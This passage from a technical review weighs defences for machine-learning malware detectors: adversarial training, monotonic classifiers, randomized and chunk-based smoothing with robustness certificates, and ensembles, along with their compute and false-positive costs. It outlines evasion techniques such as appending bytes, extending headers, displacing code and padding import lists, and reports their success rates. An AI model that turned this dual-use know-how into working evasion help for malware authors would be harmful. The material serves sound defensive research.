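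The 258 hours also exclude the search for the best model. The team trained 375 models with different settings and spent several months attacking them all. Because they chose the winner by its results on the same 100 files, the 17% is probably somewhat optimistic. To shorten such searches, the team also predicted robustness from quicker measurements, such as how sharply a model's output changes with its input and how well it resists the quick appending attack. The predictions correlated with the measured results at 0.90 or higher, and using them could avoid 50–80% of the computing. The winner's score can't be compared with the EMBER trees' 0.80, since the attacks differ and *EXE-Bench* tested no adversarially trained models.

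A similar shortcut is possible for models that use extracted features. The security company ReversingLabs describes altering lists of features during training, without building any files. It changes header fields and features that appear only in harmless files, because a detector should not depend on them. This takes little enough computation to do for every file in the training set, but some of the altered lists may not correspond to any real program.

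### Newer attacks and repeated rounds

The three attacks in the Lucas studies are now well understood, and attackers have others. MalGuise, published in 2024, changes the order in which control passes between parts of a program. It evaded an ordinary MalConv more than 90% of the time when researchers at Purdue University reran it.

One response is to keep attacking and retraining the classifier until the attacks stop working. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, trained random forests on EMBER features for three malware families. They attacked each forest with the MAB-Malware tool, retrained it on the files that evaded detection, and repeated the cycle for three to five rounds.

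| Family | Evasion before | After one round | After repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

One round barely helped with DCRat, so a vendor that trains once on a fixed collection of altered files may gain much less than it expects. The final figures are also uncertain because the study used only 500 files per family, and the percentages imply that about 50 were attacked in each test. Zero evasions in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The same tool supplied the files for both training and testing, so the results do not show how well the forests would resist a different attack.

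A low attack success rate may reflect a weak attack rather than a secure model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) introduces an attack on Android classifiers with binary features. With no limit on the number of changes, it evaded two adversarially trained models 99.45% and 96.62% of the time. A third defence had kept the success rates of 15 earlier attacks below 17%, but the new attack succeeded 94.56% of the time, or 36.34% when it changed fewer than ten features. These attacks altered feature lists, not working apps, so success rates could be lower in practice.

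### Hardening a detector that adapts every month

Concept drift makes hardening more difficult because the model and the malware both keep changing. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested AdvDA, a detector that turns each program into an image. They trained it on malware from March to May 2024 and updated it each month with 500 recent files, both malicious and harmless. After each update, they tested it on the following month's malware, for five months.

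They hardened it against two attacks. MalGuise alters real programs using only the detector's scores. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses full access to the model to change every pixel of the image by up to 2 or 8 of 255 brightness levels, which makes it a feature-space attack. The table shows average attack success rates for the undefended detector and four of the eight hardened versions.

| Trained against | PGD, 2 levels | PGD, 8 levels | MalGuise | Clean detection | Hours per update |
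|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD, 2 levels | 3.7% | 86.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% | 1.08 |
| PGD, 8 levels | 1.2% | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, recent files only | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and recent files | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Training against MalGuise gave no protection from PGD. MalGuise succeeded against the six PGD-trained versions of the detector between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time, compared with 12.9% for the undefended detector, but the results varied so much from month to month that these differences mean little. Training against small PGD changes also left the detector vulnerable to larger ones.

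Adversarial training took 3 to 76.8 times as long as normal training. The slowest version also required attacking all the older malware, which took 17.66 hours. It lowered MalGuise's success rate by only two points more than training on recent files alone, and the detector lost more than half of its clean detection. Training on recent files alone was clearly the better choice against MalGuise, since it took about three times as long as normal training and lost almost no clean detection.

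Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine versions had detected, which made the comparison fair. But the weakest version detected so little that each test used only 54 to 541 files, most of them easy to detect. Attacks on less obvious malware would probably succeed more often.

### Why the cost recurs

A vendor must repeat adversarial training every time it updates its model. Antivirus companies retrain continuously as they collect new samples, according to *Fast & Furious* (2022), a study that treats malware detection as a changing data stream. Each new model has its own weaknesses, so the vendor has to make new altered files to expose them.

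With monthly updates, the 173 days of computing for the three-attack model would keep about six machines running continuously. GreedyBlock's 258 hours would occupy one machine for about a third of the month. Testing would add to this, since the attacks that the 2023 study used to evaluate its models took about 17 days of computing per model.

In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) cite about 450,000 new malicious samples a day and conclude that full retraining soon becomes impractical. Training only on new files takes less computation, but the model may become worse at detecting older malware.

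### Detections lost in an update

An update can also lose detections without lowering average accuracy. Suppose the old model detects 90 of 100 malicious files. The new model also detects 90, but it has gained five and lost five others. An attacker who retries old malware after each update could find the five it lost.

Kozak, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Windows Malware Detectors*, counted such losses for boosted trees trained on EMBER features. They retrained the trees from scratch with 119,411 altered malicious files added to the original data, then compared the old and new models on 16,323 malicious files, most of them altered. The last column adds the losses as a share of the old model's detections, calculated from its recall.

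| False positive rate | Altered files detected, old → new | Unaltered files detected, old → new | Old detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.2% → 98.2% | 90.9% → 95.7% | 169 (1.1%) |
| 0.1% | 52.4% → 87.0% | 52.4% → 82.4% | 630 (7.4%) |
| 0.01% | 31.9% → 32.3% | 37.5% → 25.0% | 2,305 (43%) |

At a 1% false positive rate, the update looks almost entirely like an improvement. At 0.01%, which is closer to what a finished product needs, the new model misses 43% of the files the old one caught. A vendor that compares only the averages would not notice this, because the new model detects about as many files in total.

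Fine-tuning the old trees lost 64 detections at a 0.1% false positive rate, compared with 630 for full retraining. It took 24 seconds instead of 1,374, though neither time appears to include making the altered files. But it raised detection of altered files only to 64.7%. On files from 2022 to 2024, with the thresholds originally set for 1% false positives, the fine-tuned model detected 79% of malware, compared with 71% for the old model and 54% for the fully retrained one.

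Kozak and colleagues had a reason to look for regressions, because they were promoting an alternative, a second model that checks whatever the first one passes and so cannot undo its detections. But their counts are straightforward, and Ghiani and colleagues found the same problem in Android detectors, where 3–6% of malware escaped detection after updates.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss when the new model's output moves away from the old one's, with extra weight on files the old model classified correctly. For each file, the penalty is

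(α + β · c) · ½ ‖f_new(x) − f_old(x)‖²,

where c is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α and β set the two weights. This roughly halved the regressions, usually without much loss of detection. It leaves scan time alone, since only training needs the old model. Signatures can cover the exact files that an update loses, but a slightly changed copy may escape both the signature and the new model.

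### Models whose score can only rise

Another approach restricts what the model can learn. In a monotonic classifier, raising a feature never lowers the score, so attacks that only raise features fail by design. A toy model might give a program two points for each suspicious import and one for each section, and raise an alarm at ten. A program with four such imports and three sections scores 11. Adding more imports or sections cannot bring the score below 11, so the model still detects the program.

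Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove the general result. Let M be the set of changes available to the attacker. If no change in M can lower any feature, and the classifier f is monotonic, then a program P and any altered version P′ satisfy

φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), and therefore f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)).

If P is above the threshold, P′ is too. This guarantee holds however many bytes the attacker adds. It would have stopped the Cylance bypass, because adding strings from a video game could not have lowered a file's score.

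A monotonic model needs features that cannot decrease when an attacker adds bytes to a file, and many features in the EMBER set can. For example, if 1,000 of a file's 10,000 bytes have a certain value, their share is 10%. Adding 10,000 bytes with other values cuts the share to 5% but leaves the count at 1,000. The model can therefore safely use the count but not the share.

Monotonic models lose accuracy because an ordinary model recognizes harmless software largely by signs such as the presence of a certificate, and a monotonic model must ignore any of these that an attacker could add. Gimenez and colleagues describe the loss of detection in earlier monotonic malware models as significant.

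Attackers can respond by removing or hiding content instead of adding it. Someone with the malware's source code can remove a static import, which lowers a count and falls outside the guarantee. Some attackers already do something similar. A security executive told Help Net Security that the TrickBot malware avoids storing the names of the functions it uses in readable form. The guarantee holds only as long as the defender's list M keeps up with such methods.

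### Learning which features to trust

Choosing features by hand leaves many out. Gimenez and colleagues selected only 40, compared with more than 2,000 in EMBER. Their features are hard to change without source code, and include the number of sections, the number of imported functions and signs of tampering such as a modified DOS program.

Their second method, ERDALT, learns new features by combining existing ones. Suppose an attacker can replace one library function with an equivalent. The count of the first falls by one and the count of the second rises by one, so neither is safe alone, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT looks for such combinations by comparing the features of malicious files before and after alteration. It places a linear layer W, which computes weighted sums of the features, in front of a monotonic classifier. Training pushes W to satisfy

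Wδ ≥ 0

for every observed change δ in the features. Then W(x + δ) is at least Wx, and the classifier's score cannot fall.

A square layer should add little to scanning time and memory use. For EMBER's current 2,568 features, it would need about 6.6 million multiplications and 26 MB of memory, well within a laptop budget of half a second and 200 MB.

The paper reports a limited reduction in detection. According to Help Net Security's *New framework aims to outsmart malware evasion tricks* (2025), ERDALT did better than adversarial training or hand-picked features alone, but it did not remove the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Its protection is also narrower than that of a monotonic model with suitable features. The proof assumes that training covers every possible δ and that each alteration changes the features in the same way for every program. Real alterations often depend on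 the program, and an attacker can look for one missing from the training examples.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one acting on transformed features, so in principle monotonicity need not reduce accuracy. But the proof builds the transformation from the robust detector itself, so it is little help to someone who does not already have a robust detector.

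### Giving the model less to read

A simpler measure is to withhold from the classifier the parts of a file that attackers can change most easily. Cylance did this when it removed some features after the 2019 bypass. For networks that read raw bytes, the equivalent is to set all non-executable bytes to zero before classification. Lucas and colleagues cite earlier work in which zeroing these bytes made attacks on them much less successful while keeping accuracy high. Zeroing gives no protection against attacks on the code itself, and an attacker may be able to disguise which bytes are executable.

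Hiding code from the classifier reduces detection of unmodified malware much more. When Lucas and colleagues hid a random 25% of the executable bytes, this detection fell from 96% to 56% at a 0.1% false positive rate, while displacement attacks still succeeded 65% of the time, down from 86%. Rewriting every program's instructions into a standard form can defeat replacement attacks without hiding anything, but the scanner must first disassemble each file, which may take too long for everyday use.

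A smaller feature set can make scanning faster, but only if it lets the scanner skip work. Dropping a thousand features that come from a single table of imports saves little time. Dropping every feature that depends on the file's full contents would save more, since the scanner could stop after the headers, but the scanner would also miss anything malicious in the code.

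## Running one model many times: smoothing defences

Unlike adversarial training and robust features, smoothing adds computation to every scan. The scanner makes many altered copies of a file, or cuts it into pieces, then runs the same model on each and takes a majority vote. To evade detection, an attacker has to make the model misclassify about half of the copies or pieces, rather than a single file.

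### Voting on random copies

Randomized smoothing began in image recognition, where researchers add small random amounts to each pixel's brightness. Bytes are codes, not quantities, so for programs researchers hide some of them instead. Masking replaces randomly chosen bytes with a blank symbol, while deletion removes them and makes the copy shorter. The scanner then works as follows:

1. Make n copies of the file, hiding each byte with probability p.
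2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Count the copies that the model calls malicious.
4. Flag the file if they make up at least half.

If the model f returns 1 for a malicious copy and 0 for a harmless one, the number of votes for malware is

k = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ),

and the scanner raises an alarm when k/n ≥ ½. With 14 malicious votes out of 20, k/n is 0.7 and the scanner flags the file.

The vendor has to train the model on copies altered in the same way, because an ordinary model does badly on files with many bytes hidden. The method suits raw-byte networks best. Hiding random bytes damages the headers, so most EMBER features would be missing or wrong, and the altered program won't run, which rules out dynamic analysis.

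Gibert, Zizzo and Le (2023), in *Towards a Practical Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors*, tested masking with MalConv on about 77,000 Windows programs of up to 1 MB. They masked each byte with a probability of 20% and classified each file by a vote over 100 masked copies. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 98.03% to 97.61%. When they attacked the detector, they used 20 copies per vote to save time. Against an attack that added 4,096 bytes near the start of each file, ordinary MalConv detected 40.8% of the altered files and the smoothed version detected 67.0%.

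That is a real gain, but a third of the altered files still evaded detection. Masking is poorly suited to this kind of attack because most of the attacker's content still affects every vote. With 20% of bytes masked, about 3,277 of the 4,096 added bytes remain in each copy.

### Voting on pieces of a file

Chunk-based smoothing, also called "(de)randomized smoothing", keeps the attacker's content out of most votes. The scanner splits the file into chunks, and the model classifies each one without seeing the rest. The voting formula stays the same, with chunks in place of copies. If an attacker adds 4,096 bytes in one place and nothing else moves, only one or two chunks change.

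During training, the model receives one random piece of a file at a time, with the whole file's label. In *A Robust Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors*, Gibert, Zizzo and colleagues (2024) used pieces each 5% of the file, taken either at random positions or in order from start to end. They used the same data as the masking study, so the two sets of results can be compared.

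| | Ordinary MalConv | Masked copies | Random pieces | Pieces in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered files | 98.03% | 97.61% | 97.34% | 97.63% |
| Detected after 4,096 bytes added near the start | 40.8% | 67.0% | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| Detected after ten sections of harmless content added | 42.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 94.8% |

The attack near the start normally follows the network's gradients, which show how each byte affects the score. A majority vote has no usable gradient, so the researchers replaced this step with a trial-and-error search when they attacked the smoothed models. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a weaker attack.

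In *DRSM*, Saha, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied the number of pieces by dividing MalConv's 2 MB input into 4 to 24 equal windows. They tested the models on programs collected in 2022. For each model, they then attacked 200 malicious files that it had detected. The last three columns give attack success rates.

| Windows | Accuracy on unaltered files | Bytes appended | DOS header extended | Code displaced |
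|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 98.61% | 82.5% | 98% | 89.5% |
| 4 | 98.18% | 10% | 72% | 42% |
| 8 | 97.79% | 7% | 78% | 35.5% |
| 12 | 95.88% | 1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 24 | 90.24% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Using more windows makes the detector harder to attack but less accurate, because each window is smaller and less likely to contain enough evidence of malware. Eight windows reduce accuracy by less than one point and stop most appending attacks, but 78% of the files with an extended header evade detection. Extending the header shifts everything after it, which changes the contents of every later window.

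These attacks targeted the underlying model, and none was designed to alter every window. Saha and colleagues call such an attack "challenging but not infeasible", since the attacker would need to know the window size and find bytes to change in each window. The 1% figures therefore come from attacks that were not adapted to the vote.

Neither study gives its accuracy at a fixed false positive rate, so the small losses on unaltered files could hide a large rise in false alarms. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte and colleagues also left smoothed models at majority voting instead of setting them to 1% false positives, saying that changing the models' output might interfere with their guarantees. But a vendor can adjust the threshold that the model applies to each copy or piece without changing how the votes are counted, so any guarantee that depends only on the votes still holds.

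### What a certificate guarantees

Those guarantees, called robustness certificates, are the main thing smoothing offers that adversarial training does not. A certificate is a proof, for one particular file, that no change within a stated limit can alter the detector's verdict, even if the change comes from an attack nobody has invented yet.

Suppose a scanner cuts a 1 MB file into 20 pieces of 50 KB, and the model classifies 16 as malicious and 4 as harmless. An attacker may overwrite one continuous stretch of 100 KB, which touches two pieces, or three if it starts partway through one. Whatever bytes the attacker writes, at most three votes change from malicious to harmless, so the scanner still flags the file by at least 13 votes to 7.

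In general, a stretch of p bytes can touch at most Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1 pieces of z bytes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Each changed vote takes one from the malicious side and adds one to the harmless side. If the scanner treats ties as malware, the verdict is therefore safe when

malicious votes ≥ harmless votes + 2Δ.

Here, 16 ≥ 4 + 2Δ holds for Δ up to 6, so the certificate covers any single overwritten stretch of up to 250 KB, a quarter of the file.

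However, the certificate does not cover seven separate ten-byte changes, even though they total only 70 bytes. If they fall in seven different pieces and flip all seven votes, the count becomes 9 to 11. Such an attack may fail in practice, since the attacker must mislead the model seven times, but the proof does not rule it out. A certificate can also apply to a wrong verdict: if the model classifies a malicious file as harmless by a wide margin, the certificate proves only that changes within its limit will not reverse that verdict.

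Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test files that the detector both classifies correctly and certifies against changes up to a given size. With eight windows, Saha and colleagues certified 40.85% of their test files against a single change of 250 KB. With 24 windows they certified 53.97%, but only against a change of 80 KB. Both figures are far below the accuracy on unaltered files, probably in part because many programs are small. A 500 KB program fills only two of the eight windows, and the detector ignores the padding in the rest, so the program cannot reach the four-vote margin that even the smallest certificate requires.

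### Certificates from random deletion

With random copies, the reasoning uses probabilities. Suppose the model would call a share μ of all possible copies malicious, and the attacker changes r bytes. A random copy loses all r of them with probability pʳ, where p is the chance of deleting each byte. Such a copy could equally have come from the original file, so its vote is unaffected. At worst, every other copy votes for the attacker, and the verdict is still safe if

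μ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½.

At p = 0.995 and r = 128, pʳ is about 0.526, so a file with a unanimous vote keeps at least 52.6% of that vote after any change of 128 bytes. Changing 139 bytes could bring that share below half.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, proved this result for any mixture of inserted, deleted and replaced bytes, anywhere in the file. They tested it with MalConv on two collections. Sleipnir2 contains malware from a public archive and harmless programs from a single Windows 7 machine with over 300 software packages. VTFeed contains files submitted to VirusTotal over two weeks in 2020, so it is closer to what a real scanner processes.

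| Collection | Bytes deleted from each copy | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | None | 98.9% | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | None | 98.9% | – |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

A model can work with 0.5% of a file because the votes come from 1,000 different copies, which together contain more than 99% of the bytes, and because some evidence, such as how often each byte value occurs, survives deletion. The paper's best-known result is a certified accuracy of 91% on Sleipnir2 for changes of up to 128 bytes. Checking every possible change of that size would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs of the model.

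The loss looks larger when measured by missed malware. At a 0.5% false positive rate, the version with 99.5% deletion missed 6.8% of Sleipnir2's malicious files, compared with 1.8% for ordinary MalConv. On VTFeed, accuracy dropped by 12 points, and the guarantee covered only 68 bytes.

The certified changes are also small next to real attacks. Of the attacks that Huang and colleagues tried, two that edit headers changed a median of 17 and 58 bytes, and the certificates often cover changes of this size. But those attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time even against ordinary MalConv. The more dangerous ones changed a median of 17 KB, 35 KB and 2.1 MB. For such attacks the certificate gives no assurance, and only testing can show whether smoothing helps. (Research on certificates continues. *Towards Certified Malware Detection (2026)* compares a smoothed classifier with its base model on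 clean and noisy inputs, but random noise is a much easier test than bytes chosen by an attacker.)

### The cost of repeated passes

The time to scan a file with smoothing is roughly

T = R + n(c + bs),

where R is the time to read the file, n the number of passes, c the fixed cost of each pass, including making the copy or piece, b the model's time per byte and s the number of bytes in each pass. The number of passes matters less than the total number of bytes, n × s, unless the fixed cost is high.

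The next table uses invented figures for a 1 MB file. The model takes 80 milliseconds per megabyte, plus a fixed 2 milliseconds per pass. The figures exclude reading time.

| Method | Bytes processed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over the whole file | 1 MB | 82 ms |
| 100 masked copies | 100 MB | 8,200 ms |
| 20 pieces of 50 KB, covering the whole file | 1 MB | 120 ms |
| 12 pieces of 50 KB, covering 60% of the file | 0.6 MB | 72 ms |

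Masked copies are slow because a blank symbol takes as long to process as a byte. Processing twelve small pieces can be faster than one pass over the whole file, but in this case only because the scanner skips 40% of the file, which may contain the malicious code. If each run had a fixed overhead of 5 milliseconds, the twelve pieces would take 108 milliseconds and the single pass 85. Splitting saves more time with models whose computation grows with the square of the input length, as in a standard transformer. Twelve equal pieces covering the whole file would then need a twelfth of the computation of a single pass.

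Measurements with MalConv show no such speed-up. In the 2024 study by Gibert and colleagues, a single pass took 0.097 seconds per file on a laptop-class processor. Running the model on random pieces of the file took 0.230 seconds (2.4 times as long), on pieces taken in order 0.287 seconds (3.0 times), and on masked copies 1.65 seconds (17 times). On a graphics processor, voting on pieces was about four times slower than a single pass but still took under 0.03 seconds.

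Voting on pieces could therefore fit the half-second laptop limit in the sample budget. But these times are averages for files of up to 1 MB on a fast processor, and P99 latency on a cheaper machine would be higher. Voting on masked copies exceeds the limit on average. The 2023 masking study recorded an even larger gap, 3.38 seconds against 0.016 seconds.

Deletion shortens the copies, so the model has much less to process. For a 1 MB file with 99% of bytes deleted, Huang and colleagues classified 1,000 copies in 0.04 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, but making the copies took 8.79 seconds. Their unoptimised code made the copies one at a time on the main processor, so a vendor could probably reduce this time considerably. As measured, the scan would exceed the sample budget's eight seconds for a cloud verdict.

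### Verdicts need fewer passes than certificates

A scanner needs only enough copies to tell which verdict has the majority. If the model would classify 60% of all possible copies as malicious, a random sample of 20 copies has a malicious majority about 76% of the time, and a sample of 100 about 97%. A larger majority takes fewer copies to detect. When the vote is close, two scans of the same file can give different verdicts if each draws new random copies.

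A certificate needs a reliable lower limit for μ, not just a majority. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies for the verdict and another 4,000 for a certificate that holds with 95% probability. The extra copies matter most when the vote is close. At 99.5% deletion, a 60% vote certifies a change of about 18 bytes with 4,000 copies, but only 2 bytes with 100.

At 95% deletion, the smoothed model took 65 hours of computing to classify and certify the 13,904 Sleipnir2 test files, or about 17 seconds per file. Ordinary MalConv classified them in five minutes. On VTFeed, at 97% deletion, the smoothed model took 500 hours, or about 65 seconds per file, while ordinary MalConv took four minutes.

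Users don't have to wait for a certificate, because only the verdict determines whether a file may open. A vendor can compute certificates beforehand on a sample of files to measure how robust the detector is. A published running time that includes certificates will therefore greatly overstate the delay in daily use. Defences that classify pieces of a file avoid this extra computation, because a file has a limited number of pieces and the scanner can classify them all. The vote count is then exact, and the certificate takes only a subtraction.

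### When harmless content outvotes the malware

Majority voting assumes that the attacker controls a minority of the file. In the earlier example, with 16 malicious votes and 4 harmless ones, an attacker could add 13 pieces (650 KB) of content from ordinary software to the 1 MB file. If the model correctly classifies all 13 as harmless, the count becomes 17 harmless to 16 malicious, and the file passes even though the votes on the original pieces haven't changed.

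Random copies have the same weakness, because the added content makes up about the same share of each copy as it does of the whole file. Huang and colleagues tested this with an attack that adds sections from harmless programs, with a median change of 2.1 MB. Their defence deleted 97% of the bytes from each of 100 copies and took a vote across the results. The table gives attack success rates, counting an attack as successful if any of five attempts worked.

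| Attack | Collection | Ordinary MalConv | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless sections added | Sleipnir2 | 99.2% | 54.1% |
| Harmless sections added | VTFeed | 76.2% | 100% |
| Unused space and file end rewritten | Sleipnir2 | 57.9% | 85.3% |
| Unused space and file end rewritten | VTFeed | 96.0% | 43.9% |
| Code displaced | Sleipnir2 | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| Code displaced | VTFeed | 94.1% | 74.5% |

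(In the last two attacks, the attacker had full access to the model.)

In two of the six cases, smoothing made the detector easier to evade. Some attacks work even if the attacker doesn't know about the vote. When the researchers added sections to files to evade ordinary MalConv and then tested those files on the smoothed model, 99.6% and 100% evaded it. Other attacks carried over from ordinary MalConv succeeded at most 2.9% of the time. Similarly, Gibert and colleagues write on their project's web page that their own masking defence "slightly increases" robustness and that attacks with huge payloads have bypassed it.

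Chunk voting did far better against the same type of attack in the other two studies, but under easier conditions. Gibert and colleagues didn't let the attack more than double a file's size. The attack tested by Saha and colleagues succeeded on only 24% of files even against ordinary MalConv, so its 1–4% success rate against the smoothed models is weak evidence that they would withstand a stronger version.

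The vote misclassifies some malware even when no attacker has altered it to evade detection. If someone hides a small malicious routine in a large legitimate program, most of the pieces are harmless. Training adds to the problem by labelling every piece of a malicious file as malicious, including code that the file shares with ordinary software. Gibert and colleagues suggest labelling pieces individually, which would be more accurate but take much more work.

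*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this problem by padding the headers and every section to a multiple of the piece size before the vote. Each section then starts at the beginning of a new piece. If an attacker adds a section or extends the header, the new content fills its own pieces and the existing pieces don't change. This should remove the shifting that made header extension so effective against DRSM.

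The step also strengthens certificates for added content. An added piece gives the attacker one vote without removing one from the other side, so the margin has to be only Δ instead of 2Δ, where Δ is now the number of added pieces. In the 16-to-4 example, the scanner can certify the file against 12 added pieces, or 600 KB. The paper reports better results than randomized smoothing against strong insertion attacks, with three different networks. But an attacker can defeat the vote by adding a thirteenth piece, which takes almost no effort.

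Huang and colleagues also tried dropping the majority requirement. They flagged a file if the model classified at least 5% of its copies as malicious, and adjusted the model's own threshold to keep false positives at 0.5%. The median certified change for malicious files rose from 137 to 578 bytes, while the share of malware missed stayed at about 7%. The certificates for harmless files shrank from 137 to 10 bytes, but this matters little because attackers rarely want a harmless file blocked.

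A 5% rule applied to pieces would force the attacker in the example to add more than 300 pieces, or about 15 MB, to bring 16 malicious votes below the threshold. But it would also let one wrong vote among 20 pieces block a harmless program. To keep false alarms within 0.1%, the model would have to be almost perfect on every piece. A stricter threshold for each piece would lose some of the malicious votes the rule depends on.

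## Adding more models: ensembles and sequential pipelines

Smoothing runs one model many times, whereas an ensemble runs several different models on the same file and combines their outputs. An attacker has to fool models that may rely on different evidence. A sequential pipeline runs its detectors in order and stops at the first alarm. Both designs require more computation than a single model, and each extra detector can add false alarms.

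### What a second model costs

Running models in sequence takes the sum of their times, while running them in parallel takes as long as the slowest one. The undefended laptop classifier in the sample budget takes 0.04 seconds to read a file and extract features, then 0.01 seconds to run the model. A second set of trees adds 0.01 seconds because it uses the same features. Adding MalConv, which took 0.097 seconds on a laptop-class processor, would bring the total to about 0.15 seconds in sequence or 0.1 in parallel. The parallel figure assumes idle processor cores, which the user's other programs may need on a laptop.

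Running models in parallel helps less with the slowest files. Suppose two models each take more than half a second on 1% of files, so each just meets a P99 limit of half a second. If they are slow on different files, the pair will exceed half a second on 2% of files and miss the limit.

Both arrangements use more memory with each added model, because a model that isn't already loaded has to be read from disk. A second method of feature extraction may take longer than running the second model. When SECRET (2020), a research group at the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, entered Microsoft's 2020 evasion competition, its first file parser needed more than the permitted five seconds on some files. Another parser handled the same files in about two seconds, but it read some fields differently, so the group had to adjust its model.

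Each added model is also another one the vendor must retrain and harden against new attacks. The vendor must then retest the whole system, because changing one model changes the combined false positive rate.

### How false alarms add up

The most protective rule raises an alarm if any model does. If the models have false positive rates f₁, f₂, …, fₘ, the combined rate F lies between two limits:

largest fᵢ ≤ F ≤ f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ.

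F is at the lower limit if the other models flag only harmless files that the worst model already flags, and at the upper limit if no two models flag the same harmless file. If their errors are independent,

F = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ),

which is almost the sum when the rates are small. Three independent models with rates of 0.1% give 0.2997%. A service that scans 999,000 harmless files a day would then have 2,994 false alarms instead of 999.

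A pipeline's false positive rate can come close to its upper limit, the sum of its detectors' separate rates. *SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) tested a pipeline of four detectors whose separate rates on one collection were 0.89%, 4.8%, 0.28% and 0.78%, which add up to 6.75%. The pipeline's rate was 6.4%, so the detectors mostly flagged different harmless files.

For the overall false positive rate to stay within 0.1%, three independent models would each need a rate of about 0.033%, which strict thresholds make possible. The slides for Microsoft's 2018 Black Hat talk, *Protecting the Protector*, describe a simple linear model whose false positive rate was 0.0001% when it acted only on probabilities above 0.90. Thirty such models would together add at most 0.003% to the overall rate. However, strict thresholds also miss some malware, as when Microsoft's 90% threshold let the first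 copy of Bad Rabbit run.

Other rules reduce false alarms by requiring models to agree. The next table assumes three independent models, each of which detects 60% of altered malicious files and flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

| Alarm if | Altered malware detected | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any model raises one | 93.6% | 0.30% |
| At least two do | 64.8% | 0.0003% |
| All three do | 21.6% | Almost none |

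The two-of-three rule allows looser thresholds, which would let each model detect more malware. Each could flag 1.8% of harmless files before the combined rate reached 0.1%. But this calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent. An unusual harmless program, such as an installer that unpacks compressed code, may well confuse all three. If the models always agreed, every rule in the table would detect 60% of malware and flag 0.1% of harmless files, the same as a single model.

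### Models that fail differently

An extra model improves detection only on files that the others miss. Two models that each miss 10% of altered files will together miss 1% if their errors are independent and 10% if they miss the same files. Models are more likely to miss different files if they use different features, training data or learning methods. A second model that reuses the first model's features adds the least computation, but it is also the most likely to share the first model's weaknesses.

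Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples*, tried to create differences within one feature set. They trained ten neural networks, each on a random half of 106,428 features that describe a program's behaviour, and averaged the results:

P(y | x) = (1/10) Σ P(y | x, fᵢ),

where P(y | x, fᵢ) is the probability that network fᵢ gives to label y for file x. A change to one feature reaches only about five of the ten networks. Real alterations usually move many features, however, and if ten features change, the chance that a particular network uses none of them is about 1 in 1,000. The team built the ensemble for a contest whose organisers withheld the correct answers, so the paper gives no measure of its robustness.

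*Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an ensemble whose members all depended on the same evidence, the list of functions a program imports. Two of the four classifiers used the list directly and two used a compressed version, and the ensemble took a weighted average of their probabilities. On unaltered files, it detected about 88% of malware, no more than its best member alone.

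The attacker knew which features the four-model ensemble used and had similar training data, but did not have its parameters. Adding 20 well-chosen imports to each malicious file's import list cut average recall from 87.5% to 30%, and adding 50 cut it to 5%. Adding 20 random imports left recall at 87%. The standard deviation for the attack with 20 well-chosen imports was 18 points over 20 repetitions.

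Those tests changed feature lists, but the team also altered ten working malicious programs and submitted them to VirusTotal. The average number of antivirus engines flagging each program fell from 48.7 to 22.3 out of about 71, and the program that was hardest to detect still triggered 12. A rule that flagged a program whenever any engine did would have caught all ten, because commercial products differ from one another much more than four classifiers trained on one feature list do. But that rule would also have raised a false alarm whenever any of the 71 products did.

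### Drawing one model at random

A defender can keep several models and scan each file with only one, chosen at random. Scan time stays close to that of a single model, though all the models must remain in memory. The false positive rate is the average of the models' rates, so false positives do not add up across models.

Random selection also makes detection an average. If an altered file evades three models out of five, an any-alarm ensemble always catches it, while random selection catches it 40% of the time. An attacker can also resubmit the same file. If it evades just one of the five models, it has a 20% chance of passing on each attempt and an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten. A vendor could use a secret key and the file's contents to choose the model, so that identical copies always get the same one, but the attacker can then change a byte to have the model chosen again.

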